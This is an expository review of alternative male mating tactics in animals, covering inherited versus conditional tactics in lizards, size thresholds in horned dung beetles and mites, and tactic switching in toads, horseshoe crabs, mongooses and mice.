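For decades, biologists thought the side-blotched lizard (*Uta stansburiana*) of western North America had three inherited types of male. Orange-throated males dominate blue-throated ones and control large territories with many females. Blue-throated males guard their females closely. Yellow-throated males hold no territory and sneak matings in other males' territories.

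Each type beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. Orange males beat blue males by force. Yellow males succeed against orange males, who have too much territory to watch, but blue males keep yellow males out by guarding. Each type does well when the type it beats is common, so the proportions rise and fall in cycles.

Most models of these cycles assumed one gene with three variants, one for each colour. Earlier studies had found that throat colour was partly heritable, but by Gross's argument this did not show that each type had its own variant.

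Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, compared the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males from one population and found a single region strongly associated with colour. The region lies next to the gene for sepiapterin reductase, an enzyme that helps make orange pigment. The enzyme also helps make a substance the body needs to produce dopamine, serotonin and adrenaline, so one gene could affect both colour and behaviour.

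The region comes in two very different versions, which can be called the orange and blue variants. Corl and colleagues then determined which variants each male carried, this time including 20 yellow males:

| Throat colour | Two blue variants | One of each | Two orange variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Blue | 9 | 33 | 3 |
| Yellow with a blue patch | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| All yellow | 4 | 2 | 4 |

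Every orange male had two orange variants, and nearly every blue male had at least one blue variant. There was no yellow variant, as yellow males' versions of the region did not form a group of their own. Most yellow males had the same genetic make-up as blue males. Since yellow males with a blue patch are the more common kind in the field, Corl and colleagues estimate that about 91% of all yellow males carry a blue variant.

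Seven of the 109 males do not fit this scheme. Field workers may have misclassified the three blue males with two orange variants, since every photographed blue male carried a blue variant. The four yellow males with two orange variants were smaller than other males and may have been passing through a yellow phase. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested.

### Evidence that yellow males follow a conditional rule

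Corl and colleagues propose that a male with a blue variant turns blue and guards females if he acquires a territory, and turns yellow and sneaks if he does not. Earlier observations and experiments support this proposal. Some yellow males turned blue late in the breeding season, typically when a territory became vacant. A search of the rest of the genome found no other gene that distinguished yellow males, although a sample of 20 could easily miss a variant with a modest effect.

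Fourteen years of field counts provided a further test. If blue and yellow males share a variant, they should become common in the same years, when orange males are scarce. If there are three variants, each colour should instead tend to decline slightly as either of the others increases. Blue and yellow males did rise and fall together (*P* = 0.032), and blue males were much rarer in years when orange males were common (*P* = 0.001). The first result matters more, because the three proportions add up to one, so some negative relationship with orange is expected under either model. That result supports the two-variant model, but only moderately, because there are only 14 data points.

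Researchers could test this directly by giving territories to some young males with a blue variant and withholding them from others. If Corl and colleagues are right, the first group should mostly turn blue and the second mostly yellow. Until someone does this, the evidence that there is no yellow variant is stronger than the evidence for the exact cue that makes a male yellow.

The revised genetic model also changes the explanation for why all three types persist. Corl and colleagues simulated populations over 1,000 generations, letting chance affect which variants were passed on. In populations of 100, the three-variant model lost at least one variant in 91% of runs. The two-variant model, with 40% of blue-variant carriers becoming yellow, lost a variant in 3% of runs. When the proportions of carriers becoming blue or yellow depended on the number of orange males, no run lost a variant.

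The likely reason is that blue and yellow males help preserve each other's genes. In a three-variant population, blue males can become so rare during a bad phase of the cycle that their variant disappears by chance. If yellow males carry the same variant, it survives in them, and some of their sons can become blue when guarding becomes advantageous again.

However, the orange variant took over if too few carriers became yellow. The two-variant model was more stable than the three-variant model at every population size when 30 to 60% of carriers became yellow. The estimate from field data is about 64%, just outside that range. One version of the two-variant model also matched the timing of natural cycles better. Its cycles lasted six generations, close to the five years seen in nature, while those of the three-variant model lasted 44 generations.

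Plasticity, the ability of one genetic make-up to produce different forms, also helps explain how the game began. Three inherited types would require at least two mutations. After the first, there would be only two types, and one would eliminate the other, as paper beats rock when there are no scissors. If a single genetic variant already produces both guarders and sneakers, only one mutation is needed to add the third type.

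Two of the explanations therefore apply to side-blotched lizards. The difference between orange males and the rest is inherited, while the difference between blue and yellow males appears to be conditional. Researchers who found in a breeding study that orange fathers produce orange sons would have correctly concluded that the orange type is inherited, but they could have wrongly assumed the same about the yellow type.

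### An aggressive type that displaces the others

The common wall lizard (*Podarcis muralis*) of Europe also has three throat colours: white, yellow and orange. Corl and colleagues note that its orange and white forms are associated with DNA next to the same gene as in side-blotched lizards, although the two species' ancestors separated about 179 million years ago. Yellow in wall lizards is linked to a variant of another gene, but Corl and colleagues found no sign that this gene is involved in side-blotched lizards. Yellow can therefore be inherited in one species and conditional in another.

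The wall lizard's colour types had coexisted for millions of years, but many populations are now losing them. Uller, Feiner and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism*, trace the loss to the spread of a new form that is larger and more aggressive, with green and black markings and a throat that is always white. The Max Planck Society's *'Hulk' wall lizards cause millions of years of color diversity to disappear* (2026) describes data from 220 populations. As the new form spread from the area around Rome, yellow and orange throats disappeared, and some populations now have only white throats.

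The new form's traits are inherited. In *Adaptive introgression reveals the genetic basis of a sexually selected syndrome*, Feiner, Yang and colleagues found that a region of about 400,000 DNA letters plays a major part in them, and that the form's genetic make-up helps keep the traits together as they spread into other populations through interbreeding.

Uller and colleagues think that the colours were lost because the newcomers' aggression changed the competition between males, so that yellow and orange males no longer gained an advantage when rare. Their genetic data suggest that the loss was not caused by genes for white throats that sit beside the genes for the new form and spread with them. The colours also disappeared in neighbouring lineages that had acquired the green and black appearance by interbreeding. The aggression explanation fits the pattern across populations, but the pattern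 alone does not show how yellow and orange males lose matings to the newcomers.

If that interpretation is right, the wall lizards illustrate a risk that inherited types face and conditional tactics largely avoid. Once a population has lost the variants for yellow and orange throats, those types can return only through migration or new mutations, even if the aggressive males later become scarce. A conditional tactic can go unused for a time and reappear when conditions favour it, as long as the males still carry the rule for when to use it.

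## Locating the size at which males switch

If males follow a conditional rule based on size, they should switch tactics at a particular size, and a male's food should help determine whether he ends up above or below that size. The most detailed evidence comes from horned dung beetles, because a male's body and horns are easy to measure and his horns are a good guide to how he mates.

### Guarding and sneaking underground

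*Onthophagus acuminatus* lives in the forests of Panama and feeds on the dung of howler monkeys. The female digs a tunnel beneath the dung, packs pieces of it into balls and lays one egg in each. She mates repeatedly while doing this, almost always inside the tunnel. For *Alternative reproductive tactics and male-dimorphism in the horned beetle Onthophagus acuminatus*, Emlen (1997) watched the beetles in a layer of soil between two panes of glass 5 mm apart, under red light, which the beetles cannot see.

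A large, horned male guards by blocking the tunnel entrance, patrolling the tunnel, and butting and pushing any intruder until one of them leaves. Small males, with tiny horns or none, dig side tunnels that usually start less than 2 cm from the guarded one. Of 24 side tunnels, 16 met the main tunnel below the guard. Other hornless males slipped in at the top while the guard was elsewhere. Guards caught and evicted the sneaking male in 30 of 43 entries. An evicted hornless male usually stayed nearby and tried again later, while an evicted horned male almost always left to try another tunnel.

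Large males tend to have long horns, so Emlen staged fights that separated the effects of body size and horn length. When two males had horns of equal length but differed in body size, the larger won 9 of 10 fights, even though the smaller had been in the tunnel first. In 26 pairs of equal body size, the male with longer horns was more likely to win, especially if the difference was large. Horns may hinder a sneaker, however. In a related species, *Onthophagus taurus*, males with short horns run through tunnels faster than long-horned males of the same size.

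Horns only partly determine a male's behaviour. When Emlen put a hornless male alone with a female, he stayed in her tunnel and mated repeatedly, just as a horned male would. In all nine trials where a horned male was also present, the horned male guarded and the hornless one dug side tunnels. The size at which males grow horns is therefore only an indirect measure of the size at which they start guarding. It is still a fairly good one, because hornless males accounted for 23 of the 24 observations of side-tunnelling.

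### Estimating the threshold

Biologists measure a beetle's size by the width of its thorax, the part just behind the head. Plotting males' horn length against this width gives an S-shaped curve. Horn length is minimal in small males, rises abruptly over a narrow range of widths and then levels off. In *O. acuminatus* the curve is steepest at a width of about 3.35 mm.

Moczek, Hunt and colleagues (2002), in *Threshold evolution in exotic populations of a polyphenic beetle*, fitted this equation to males of *O. taurus*:

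horn length = *y*₀ + *a* *x*^*b* / (*c*^*b* + *x*^*b*)

Here *x* is the male's width, *y*₀ is the minimum horn length, *a* is the range of horn lengths, and *b* sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is halfway up at a width of *c*, which Moczek and colleagues take as the population's average threshold.

The best fit for 143 males from Bahama, North Carolina, had *y*₀ = 0.435 mm, *a* = 3.83 mm, *b* = 45.7 and *c* = 5.01 mm. With these values, a male 4.8 mm wide should have horns about 0.9 mm long, while a male 5.2 mm wide, about 8% wider, should have horns roughly four times as long, at about 3.7 mm.

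An equation of this form can yield a value for *c* even if nothing in the beetle's development switches there. Tomkins, Kotiaho and LeBas (2005), in *Matters of Scale*, argue that this had misled biologists. They compared the S-curve with a power function, in which horn length is proportional to width raised to a fixed exponent. If the exponent is large, the graph looks almost flat at first and then turns sharply upwards, as if a new process had begun. On logarithmic axes the same relationship is a straight line, whereas a real change in the growth rule should appear as a break.

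In 150 *O. taurus* males from Western Australia, Tomkins and colleagues found no such break between small and large males. A single exponent of 15.7 described most of the data, and adding a switch improved the fit by less than 1%. With that exponent, a male 10% wider than another has horns about 4.5 times as long. His wings and legs are only about 10% longer, because their exponents are close to 1. Horn length levels off only in the largest males, perhaps because they run out of resources for further growth.

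The same method did find a break in European earwigs, whose males have either short or long forceps. The two kinds overlapped widely in body size, and no single power function fitted both. Because this shows that the method can detect a break, its failure to find one in the beetles is more convincing.

The beetle result is still open to dispute. Tomkins and colleagues fitted small and large males separately and got exponents of 12.2 and 18.7. The difference was statistically significant, but they considered it minor because both values are so high. Armin Moczek measured the horns differently and disagreed. *Major Differences in Minor Allometries* replies that even in his data, the horns of small males increase more steeply with body size than other parts do.

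Under either view, a male's horns depend on his size. Tomkins and colleagues question whether small males follow a separate developmental programme. Clusters of hornless and horned males could be the two ends of one very steep curve, with few males in between. The better evidence for two tactics is therefore what males do, since guarding a tunnel is clearly different from digging around the guard. The value of *c* is still useful for measuring the body size at which horns become long and for comparing populations.

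### Food decides, not the father's horns

A dung beetle larva develops alone inside one ball of dung, so the food its parents packed there limits its growth. Its horns grow after it has stopped feeding, when its body can no longer get larger. Two patches of skin on the head grow into tightly folded tubes beneath the larva's outer casing, and the tubes unfold when it moults. In small males the same patches grow very little.

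Juvenile hormone, which controls many stages of insect development, appears to link body size to horn growth. Emlen and Nijhout (1999), in *Hormonal control of male horn length dimorphism in the dung beetle Onthophagus*, induced small *O. taurus* males to grow horns by giving them extra hormone during a sensitive period of about 30 hours. This suggests that large larvae normally have more of the hormone at that time, although the researchers had not measured hormone levels in larvae of different sizes. The size threshold could then depend on how much hormone a larva of a given size produces or on how much its horn cells need to grow.

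Emlen (1994), in *Environmental control of horn length dimorphism in the beetle Onthophagus acuminatus*, tested whether food or inheritance determines a male's horn length. He varied the amount of food that larvae received and compared the sons' horns with their fathers'. In both the food-manipulated and control groups, a son's horn length depended on the body size he reached and not on his father's horns. The estimated heritability of horn length was 0.006.

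Moczek and Emlen (1999), in *Proximate determination of male horn dimorphism in the beetle Onthophagus taurus*, reached the same conclusion about *O. taurus* by breeding beetles and comparing fathers with sons. A father's measurements predicted neither his sons' horn length nor their body size. The heritability estimate for horn length was −0.162, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero (*P* = 0.59). True heritability cannot be negative, but an estimate can fall below zero by chance. Natural variation in the amount of larval food accounted for both body size and the presence of horns. Laboratory males fell on the same S-curve as wild ones, which suggests that food explains most of the variation in nature too. Moczek (1998), in *Horn polyphenism in the beetle Onthophagus taurus*, reported that food quality also matters.

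These results are hard to reconcile with inherited types, because horned fathers should then have had more horned sons than hornless fathers. Under a conditional rule, sons can still resemble their fathers if body size is inherited, but these sons did not, because size showed no sign of passing from father to son.

### Each male inherits his own threshold

Related species of *Onthophagus* grow horns at different body sizes, so something must have evolved, even though a heritability close to zero might suggest that selection could not change the horns. The environmental threshold model, which Wade Hazel and his colleagues introduced in 1990, explains how this is possible.

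In this model, as Croll and colleagues describe it, an individual's tactic depends on a cue, such as body size, and on a threshold. The environment largely determines the cue, while many genes, each with a small effect, influence the threshold. A beetle grows horns if his size exceeds his own threshold, which may differ from his brother's.

Suppose the thresholds in a population are normally distributed with a mean of 5.0 mm and a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. A width of 5.2 mm is one standard deviation above the mean, so 84% of males have thresholds below it and will have horns if they grow to that width.

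| Male's width (mm) | Share of males that grow horns at this width |
|---|---|
| 4.6 | 2% |
| 4.8 | 16% |
| 5.0 | 50% |
| 5.2 | 84% |
| 5.4 | 98% |

A male with a threshold of 5.1 mm grows horns if he eats enough to reach 5.2 mm, but not if he reaches only 5.0 mm. A male with a threshold of 4.9 mm grows horns at either size. The two males differ genetically, but each follows a conditional rule, so a tactic can be conditional while its threshold is heritable.

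Such variation in thresholds is hard to see on a graph. The curve for Bahama also happens to be 84% of the way up at 5.2 mm, but this could mean that 84% of males of that size have full horns or that all of them have horns 84% grown. Researchers have to look at individual males to tell which is true, and they need breeding experiments to show that differences between males are genetic.

The model also shows that the difference between conditional rules and inherited types is one of degree. If food can produce any width from 4.5 to 5.5 mm, about 99% of males in the example could develop either way. If instead half the males had a threshold of 3 mm and half had a threshold of 7 mm, no realistic amount of food would change any male's form, and in practice these would be inherited types. It is useful to ask how many males of a species would change tactic if their condition varied over its natural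 range.

### Why fathers and sons may still look unrelated

The invented population also illustrates how Emlen could find almost no heritability in a trait that selection can change. Suppose that thresholds are entirely inherited and that body size, which averages 5.0 mm with a standard deviation of 0.4 mm, varies only because of food. A male's horns depend on his size minus his threshold. The variance of that difference is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20, of which thresholds contribute only 0.04, or one-fifth.

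If mating is random, about 53% of the sons of horned fathers would have horns, compared with 47% of the sons of hornless fathers. A researcher would need to raise nearly a thousand sons of each kind of father to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, so an ordinary breeding experiment could easily miss it.

If every larva got almost the same amount of food, and the standard deviation in size fell to 0.1 mm, differences in threshold would account for four-fifths of the variance. The proportions of horned sons would then be about 63% and 37%, even though no gene had changed. The heritability of a conditional tactic therefore depends on both the genes and how much the environment varies.

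This may partly explain why estimates for the bulb mite *Rhizoglyphus robini* disagree so much. Stewart, Draaijer and colleagues (2019), in *The role of genetic diversity in the evolution and maintenance*, report values from 0.18 to more than 1. An estimate above 1 cannot be literally correct, because genetic differences cannot explain more than all of the variation.

### Answering Shuster and Wade

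Shuster and Wade objected to Gross's third feature of a conditional strategy, that all individuals have the same genetic basis for the decision. They had good reason, because selection cannot change a rule if every individual carries the same version of it.

The threshold model addresses the objection by keeping the conditional rule but letting its genetic basis vary. Tomkins and Hazel favour this solution in *The status of the conditional evolutionarily stable strategy*. A similar argument arose over a later review, to which Buzatto, Hazel and Tomkins (2014) replied in *A theoretical muddle of the conditional strategy*. In a summary of the reply, Buzatto points out that modellers had been including genetic variation in thresholds since at least 1990.

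Gross's single threshold remains a useful simplification for working out where selection should move the average threshold. Suppose that the switchpoint is at 5.2 mm. A male with a threshold of 5.0 mm will grow horns when he would do better without them only if his size falls between 5.0 and 5.2 mm. With the sizes in the first example, that happens to about 19% of such males. The other 81% develop as they would with a threshold of 5.2 mm, so the difference in threshold does not affect their fitness. Among the 19%, the loss is small because the two tactics give almost equal fitness near the switchpoint. Selection should therefore move the average threshold towards the switchpoint but may take a long time to remove the variation around it.

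### Evidence that thresholds evolve

Emlen (1996), in *Artificial selection on horn length-body size allometry in the horned beetle Onthophagus*, tested whether selection could move the threshold. He bred some lines of *O. acuminatus* from males with unusually long horns for their body size, and others from males with unusually short horns for their body size. After seven generations, males in the long-horned lines began to grow horns at smaller body sizes than males in the short-horned lines. The S-curve had kept its shape but shifted sideways, as expected if selection had changed the threshold.

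Human introductions of *O. taurus*, a Mediterranean species, provided a comparable test outside the laboratory. The beetle reached North Carolina by accident in the early 1970s. Australian authorities released it at least 36 times between 1969 and 1983 as part of a biological control programme. Moczek and colleagues compared males from both places, then bred descendants of each population for two generations under identical conditions. The percentages below are calculated from their reported ratios of horned to hornless males.

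| Sample | Males measured | Average width (mm) | Estimated threshold (mm) | Horned males |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahama, North Carolina, 1996 | 143 | 5.03 | 5.01 | 50% |
| Mt. Sinai, North Carolina, 1997 | 171 | 5.09 | 4.99 | 66% |
| Margaret River, Western Australia, 1997 | 472 | 4.99 | 5.35 | 20% |
| Busselton, Western Australia, 1998 | 172 | 5.10 | 5.29 | 31% |
| North Carolina descendants, laboratory | 233 | 4.75 | 4.95 | 32% |
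| Western Australia descendants, laboratory | 369 | 4.76 | 5.30 | 8% |

The laboratory results separate the effects of size and threshold. Males in the two colonies had almost the same average width, but horns were four times as common in the North Carolina colony because its threshold was about 0.35 mm lower. Horns were rarer in both colonies than in the wild populations because the colony males were smaller, while their thresholds had hardly changed. A researcher who only counted horned males could therefore mistake the effect of a food shortage on body size for an evolved change in the threshold.

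The difference between the populations also holds despite the criticism from Tomkins and colleagues. Even if *c* does not mark a developmental switch, Australian males have shorter horns than American males of the same intermediate width, and this difference persisted in a shared environment.

Why the populations diverged is less clear. The founding beetles may have differed by chance, or genetic drift may have changed the populations while they were small. Selection may also have favoured different thresholds. For example, if males are so crowded that only the very largest gain from fighting, selection should raise the threshold. Moczek and colleagues found consistent differences in population density but did not show that density caused the divergence.

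### Experiments on mites

Bulb mites allow faster experiments because they mature in about two weeks. Some males are fighters, with a thickened third pair of legs ending in claws that they use to kill rivals. The others, called scramblers, have ordinary legs and do not fight. Well-fed juvenile males usually become fighters. Unlike the mite *Caloglyphus berlesei*, bulb mites do not seem to adjust their tactic to population density or to chemical signs of how common each kind of male is. Their average threshold should therefore respond to a change in rivals only over generations.

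Croll and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Tomkins, Hazel and others as a successful test of the threshold model. The experimenters varied the complexity of the mites' habitat, and the expression of a conditional fighting trait evolved in response. In experiments of this kind, researchers can choose which individuals start each new generation. Isabel Smallegange and Jacques Deere instead let generations overlap, so that removing males could also change the size and make-up of the population. Some results were the opposite of what the model predicted.

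According to Stewart and colleagues, the model correctly predicted how the threshold would shift under selection against fighters, but not under selection against scramblers. They suspect that the second shift was a response to changes the treatment caused in the population. The thresholds did evolve, which is consistent with their being heritable, but the results show that predicting the direction of a shift requires knowing how the treatment changes the payoffs, including any effects of crowding and food.

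Stewart and colleagues also looked for genetic differences between 76 fighters and 72 scramblers, using six variable DNA markers. The two groups differed genetically on both diets, about three times as much on a rich diet as on a poor one. The threshold model allows for genetic differences, because males with low thresholds are more likely to become fighters. But these markers were not chosen for any effect on thresholds. The comparison could also have been distorted by missing or unreadable marker data, which made up 26% of the fighters' data and 4% of the scramblers'.

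### Do small males mature early to escape death?

The usual explanation is that a small juvenile becomes a scrambler because he would lose fights as an adult. Smallegange has proposed instead that a juvenile in poor condition may do better to mature quickly without growing fighter legs, whatever his prospects in adult fights. Growing the legs takes time and resources, and juveniles face a high risk of dying.

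In Croll and colleagues' model of the bulb mite, scramblers mature in 12.6 days and fighters in 14.4. If 5% of juveniles die each day, the extra 1.8 days kill about 9% of future fighters, so a fighter needs about 10% more offspring as an adult to do as well as a scrambler. If 20% die each day, a fighter needs about 50% more. A rise in juvenile deaths can therefore raise the switchpoint even if adult fights stay the same.

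Deere and Smallegange (2023) tested this in *Individual differences in developmental trajectory leave a male polyphenic signature* by removing juveniles from laboratory populations once a week for 217 days. Some juveniles enter an optional dispersal stage when food is poor. The researchers removed all of these dispersers from one group of populations and half of them from another. From two more groups they removed equivalent proportions of other juveniles at random, and they left a fifth group alone. Each group began with three populations, but they later excluded two of the 15 because their tubes had fallen over.

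They predicted that removing juveniles at random would not change the proportion of fighters if the tactic prepares males for adult competition, but would lower it if scramblers are escaping juvenile death.

Fighters were least common where the researchers removed all the dispersers. This is weak evidence because in earlier studies males that passed through the dispersal stage always became fighters, so removing dispersers may have removed future fighters. The random removals are a better test. The proportion of fighters had fallen by the last part of the experiment at the higher removal rate, but stayed high at the lower rate and in the untouched populations. Hunger does not easily explain the difference, because the untouched populations were about the same size and received as much food.

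This supports Smallegange's explanation only tentatively. The effect appeared late and in few populations, and it is unclear how a mite could have detected that other juveniles were disappearing. Deere and Smallegange also counted fighters without measuring the threshold. When they raised offspring from all the groups with unlimited food, they found no difference between groups. However, only 14 of the 204 males became scramblers, too few to show whether the threshold had evolved.

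The two explanations are compatible, since a male's reproductive success depends both on surviving to adulthood and on what he achieves as an adult, and both assume a conditional rule. They differ on whether the threshold should shift more in response to changes in juvenile deaths or in the success of adult fighters. Dung beetles may face the same trade-off. Emlen cites work on *O. taurus* showing that growing horns prolongs development, and that more larvae are killed by soil nematodes as a result. Over many generations, soil with more of these worms should favour beetles that grow horns only at larger sizes, even if horns remain just as useful in a fight.

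## Checking when the choice is made and whether it can be reversed

A horned beetle keeps his horns even if every rival he meets is larger. According to Lucas and Howard, a male green treefrog can change from silent satellite to caller within seconds. Both may follow a conditional rule, but only the frog can still change his tactic in response to the rivals he meets as an adult.

In other species, males change tactics once during life. Schradin and Lindholm report that less competitive male African striped mice are often small and young, and become territorial breeders when they grow larger. Some damselflies change in the opposite direction. *Alternative reproductive tactics in the territorial damselfly Calopteryx maculata* describes daily counts of 600 marked males over two breeding seasons. Of these, 78% defended territories, and 14% of the territorial males also sneaked on some days. The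 sneakers had usually held territories successfully and began sneaking relatively late in life.

### Why some males commit early

Waiting lets a male see his rivals before he chooses a tactic, but he loses whatever he could have gained by preparing in advance. Suppose a male leaves 2 offspring if his tactic suits his adult status and 1 if it does not. If a cue in early life predicts his adult status correctly 90% of the time, a male who commits early will average 1.9 offspring. A male who waits and always chooses correctly leaves 2, minus whatever he loses by staying flexible, so he leaves more offspring than the early male only if that loss is less than 0.1. If the early cue is right only 60% of the time, he leaves more as long as the loss is less than 0.4.

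A male beetle that delayed the decision until adulthood would have to fight without horns. His body has stopped growing by the time his horns form, so his early cue is also reliable. A toad can stop calling without growing a new body part, and his neighbours may be different the next night, so a decision made in youth would often turn out wrong. A single change of tactic should suit species in which competitive ability mainly rises, as when a young mouse grows, or mainly falls, as when a damselfly ages.

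Adult hormone levels don't reliably show whether a tactic is reversible. Gross describes a theory in which hormones set irreversible tactics before adulthood, so adults of the different types have similar levels. Under the same theory, adults' hormone levels differ when tactics are reversible. Ruffs don't fit this theory, because their types are fixed for life but differ in testosterone as adults.

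### What happens when a rival arrives or leaves

A graph showing that large males fight and small males sneak would look the same whether the males chose their tactics as larvae or just before they were observed. The decisive test is to remove a male's rival, or change his strength relative to his rivals, and see whether the same male changes tactic. If he does, the tactic is reversible, and a difference in genes cannot explain the change. If he doesn't, he may be committed to his tactic or may still face other strong rivals.

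Frogs and toads suit this test because a loudspeaker can imitate a rival. Large natterjack toads have deeper calls than small ones. Arak played artificial calls about a metre from calling males. Males were more likely to swim away when the call was pitched like that of the largest toads at the site, and more likely to attack the loudspeaker when it was pitched like that of the smallest. Males seem to use pitch to judge whether a rival is worth attacking, but far from strictly, since the attacker was the larger male in only 56 of 92 real fights.

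Arak (1988) tested whether males become silent satellites, which is a different response from swimming away. He expected them to do so when the calls around them were at least twice as intense as their own, because females would then be unlikely to choose them. Leary, Garcia and Knapp (2006) summarise his results and those of similar experiments in *Elevated corticosterone levels elicit non-calling mating tactics in male toads*. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they give.

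| Species | What the experimenters changed | Males that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Natterjack toad | Played loud calls to callers | 9 of 16 became satellites |
| Natterjack toad | Played quiet calls to callers | 4 of 16 became satellites |
| Natterjack toad | Removed the caller near a satellite | 2 of 10 began calling |
| Green treefrog | Played calls to callers | 5 of 8 became satellites |
| Cricket frog | Played calls to callers | 3 of 24 became satellites |

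In another study of green treefrogs, 3 of 17 satellites began calling after the male beside them stopped.

These experiments tested the same males before and after a change in their rivals, and some males switched. The evidence that loudness matters is weaker, because a difference of five toads between groups of 16 could easily be due to chance. Most satellites stayed silent after they lost their caller. If a male's only rule were to call unless a stronger male was calling nearby, more of them should have started calling. Some may still have heard other strong callers, and others may have been in no state to call.

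Leary and colleagues tested the second possibility in Great Plains toads and Woodhouse's toads. They injected 10 calling males with corticosterone, a stress hormone that may rise as a male spends energy on calling, and 8 others with salt water. Observers who did not know which injection each toad had received watched for up to an hour. Seven of the 10 males given corticosterone became satellites after 20 to 52 minutes, while all 8 controls kept calling. A male's internal state can therefore change his tactic even when his surroundings stay much the same. However, the injections often raised the hormone above the highest natural levels the researchers had measured, so ordinary changes may have a smaller effect.

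Natural changes in condition accompany changes in tactic. Humfeld reports in *Satellite male green treefrogs are competitively inferior* that seven of eight males seen using both tactics were in poorer condition when they were satellites. Fixed genetic differences can't explain this, because each frog was compared with himself. But Humfeld observed the frogs without altering their condition, so something else that varied between observations could have caused the switch.

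### Horseshoe crabs that stop pairing

Some male horseshoe crabs grip a female at sea and come ashore attached to her. Others, called satellites, arrive alone, crowd around the pairs and fertilise about 40% of the eggs.

Male horseshoe crabs that arrive attached to a female and those that arrive alone do not differ in size, but *Mating Tactics of the American Horseshoe Crab (Limulus polyphemus)* (Brockmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) reports that they differ in condition. Adults never moult, so their shells become darker, pitted and overgrown with age. Researchers marked 252 males and saw each again at least three times. Of the males in the best condition, 40% usually arrived attached and 24% usually alone. Of those in the worst condition, 7% usually arrived attached and 61% alone. About a third of all the males used a mixture of tactics, so the change from arriving attached to arriving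 alone is not a strict one-way switch, although a worn shell does not recover.

A male horseshoe crab in poor condition might come ashore alone because pairing no longer suits him, or because he tried to find a female and failed. To separate these explanations, Brockmann (2002, *An experimental approach to altering mating tactics in male horseshoe crabs*) prevented males from pairing by putting small plastic bags over the claws they use to hold females. If failure to pair turned males into satellites, all the bagged males should have come ashore to look for couples. Instead, males in poor condition came ashore while those in good condition stayed at sea.

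The result is good evidence that males respond to their own condition, though condition may not be the only influence. In an analysis of 225 males, a male's original tactic also affected whether he became a satellite. The experiment took away the males' chance to pair without changing their condition, so it did not show that a male would change tactic if he became stronger or weaker.

Pairing interferes with a male's feeding because the female's tail covers his mouth while he is attached. Satellites' guts were much fuller than those of attached males. Brockmann and colleagues suggest that older males can no longer tolerate the lack of food, but they had not yet tested the idea.

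### Mongooses and mice that change roles

Banded mongooses show how often males change tactic without human interference. They live in groups with more adult males than breeding females, and the females come into season at about the same time. A guard follows one female and keeps rivals away, while sneakers try to mate with her when he is distracted. Most males are inactive, meaning they do neither. Birch, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic use of male alternative reproductive tactics in cooperatively breeding banded mongoose*, followed 320 wild males in Uganda from birth to death and analysed 3,638 transitions between consecutive breeding events. The figures below are their estimates for males that survived to the next event. The last figure for inactive males is calculated from the other two.

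| Tactic at one event | Guards at the next | Sneaks at the next | Is inactive at the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 41% | 13% | 46% |
| Sneaker | 35% | 17% | 49% |
| Inactive | 20% | 8% | 72% |

No tactic is permanent, and sneaking is the least stable. Birch and colleagues concluded that sneaking is mainly a fallback for guards displaced by stronger rivals, rather than a stage for young males growing strong enough to guard, because inactive males usually go straight to guarding.

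A guard is more likely than an inactive male to become a sneaker, but the average group has 11.6 inactive males and 3.3 guards. At the rates in the table, about twice as many new sneakers would come from inactive males as from guards. The youngest inactive males that became active were also more likely to sneak than to guard.

Older and heavier males were more likely to guard, as a conditional rule based on status predicts. Sneakers lost as much weight as guards, about 2.3% of their body weight, which may explain why weak males more often stay out of the competition. The researchers followed the same males for life, which showed that males change tactic, but they did not remove rivals or alter the males' weight, so the causes of the change are less certain.

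Male house mice can also switch between holding a territory and roaming in search of unguarded females. Darmis and Guenther (2026), in *Polyandry is shaped by male mating behavior in house mice*, studied 329 litters in four large enclosures, each with 13 nest boxes. They classed a male as territorial if he was alone in a box, or was the heaviest male in it, around the time a litter was conceived, and they counted all other adult males as roamers. The number of roamers rose with the number of adult males (a correlation of 0.94), but the number of territorial males hardly changed (0.11).

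This suggests that males roam when the territories are full, although part of the pattern follows automatically from defining every male without a territory as a roamer. Darmis and Guenther varied only the quality of the food, so their study links roaming to crowding but does not show that a particular roamer would settle if a territory became free.

*Genetically identical mice express alternative reproductive tactics depending on social conditions* describes a stronger experiment, in which the researchers did change the competition. They released males into a field setting with more territories than males, then added more males once the first ones had settled. The newcomers failed to establish territories and explored more than the residents did. The two groups were genetically identical, so inherited types cannot explain the difference. However, the experiment compared different males.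 A full test of reversibility would also require removing some residents to see whether the same newcomers then settled.

Other species do respond to such openings. Some yellow side-blotched lizards turn blue when a territory becomes vacant, and *Should Attractive Males Sneak* cites work on speckled wood butterflies in which subdominant males switched from patrolling to defending a territory when they could.

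### When size affects the payoff more than the behaviour

Large and small males may benefit from different behaviour without clearly choosing different tactics. In *Condition-dependent success of resource-based reproductive tactics across both sexes in Drosophila prolongata*, De Nardo, Mukherjee and Lüpold (2026) studied a fruit fly whose males fight over patches of food. They reared larvae on different diets to produce adults of different sizes, then filmed 319 males in 40 arenas for 30 minutes. Each arena contained males, females and two food patches.

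Large males mated more if they courted more and spent more time on the patches. For small males, neither made a detectable difference, but those that moved around more did better. Body size did not predict how long a male stayed on the patches, small males did not move significantly more than large ones, and large males were only slightly more aggressive. The results therefore do not show that large males defend food while small males roam.

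The experiment therefore provides better evidence about which behaviour benefits males than about which tactic they choose. Choices may become clearer later, since in an earlier five-day experiment larger males did better at holding patches only after the first day. Small males might abandon territories after repeated defeats, but nobody removed large males here to see whether the small ones would return.

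### Fighters choose whom to attack

A male that is committed for life to the fighting tactic still has to decide whether to attack each intruder. Male corkwing wrasse, a European fish, develop early in life into either large nest-builders or sneakers that look like females. Nest-builders defend their nests and care for the eggs. Ellis, Sørdalen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual cues elicit differential aggression towards female and female mimics*, tested how nest-builders respond to different intruders at 47 nests in Norway. In the nest entrances, they placed equal-sized wooden models covered with photographs of an unfamiliar female, a sneaker or another nest-builder.

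Males attacked female models sooner than models of either kind of male, although the researchers had expected males that could recognise a sneaker to treat him more aggressively than a female. The males could evidently distinguish females from sneakers by sight, which human experts cannot do. The type of model had no detectable effect on whether a male attacked or how many times he bit, so the only evidence for selectivity is how soon he first attacked.

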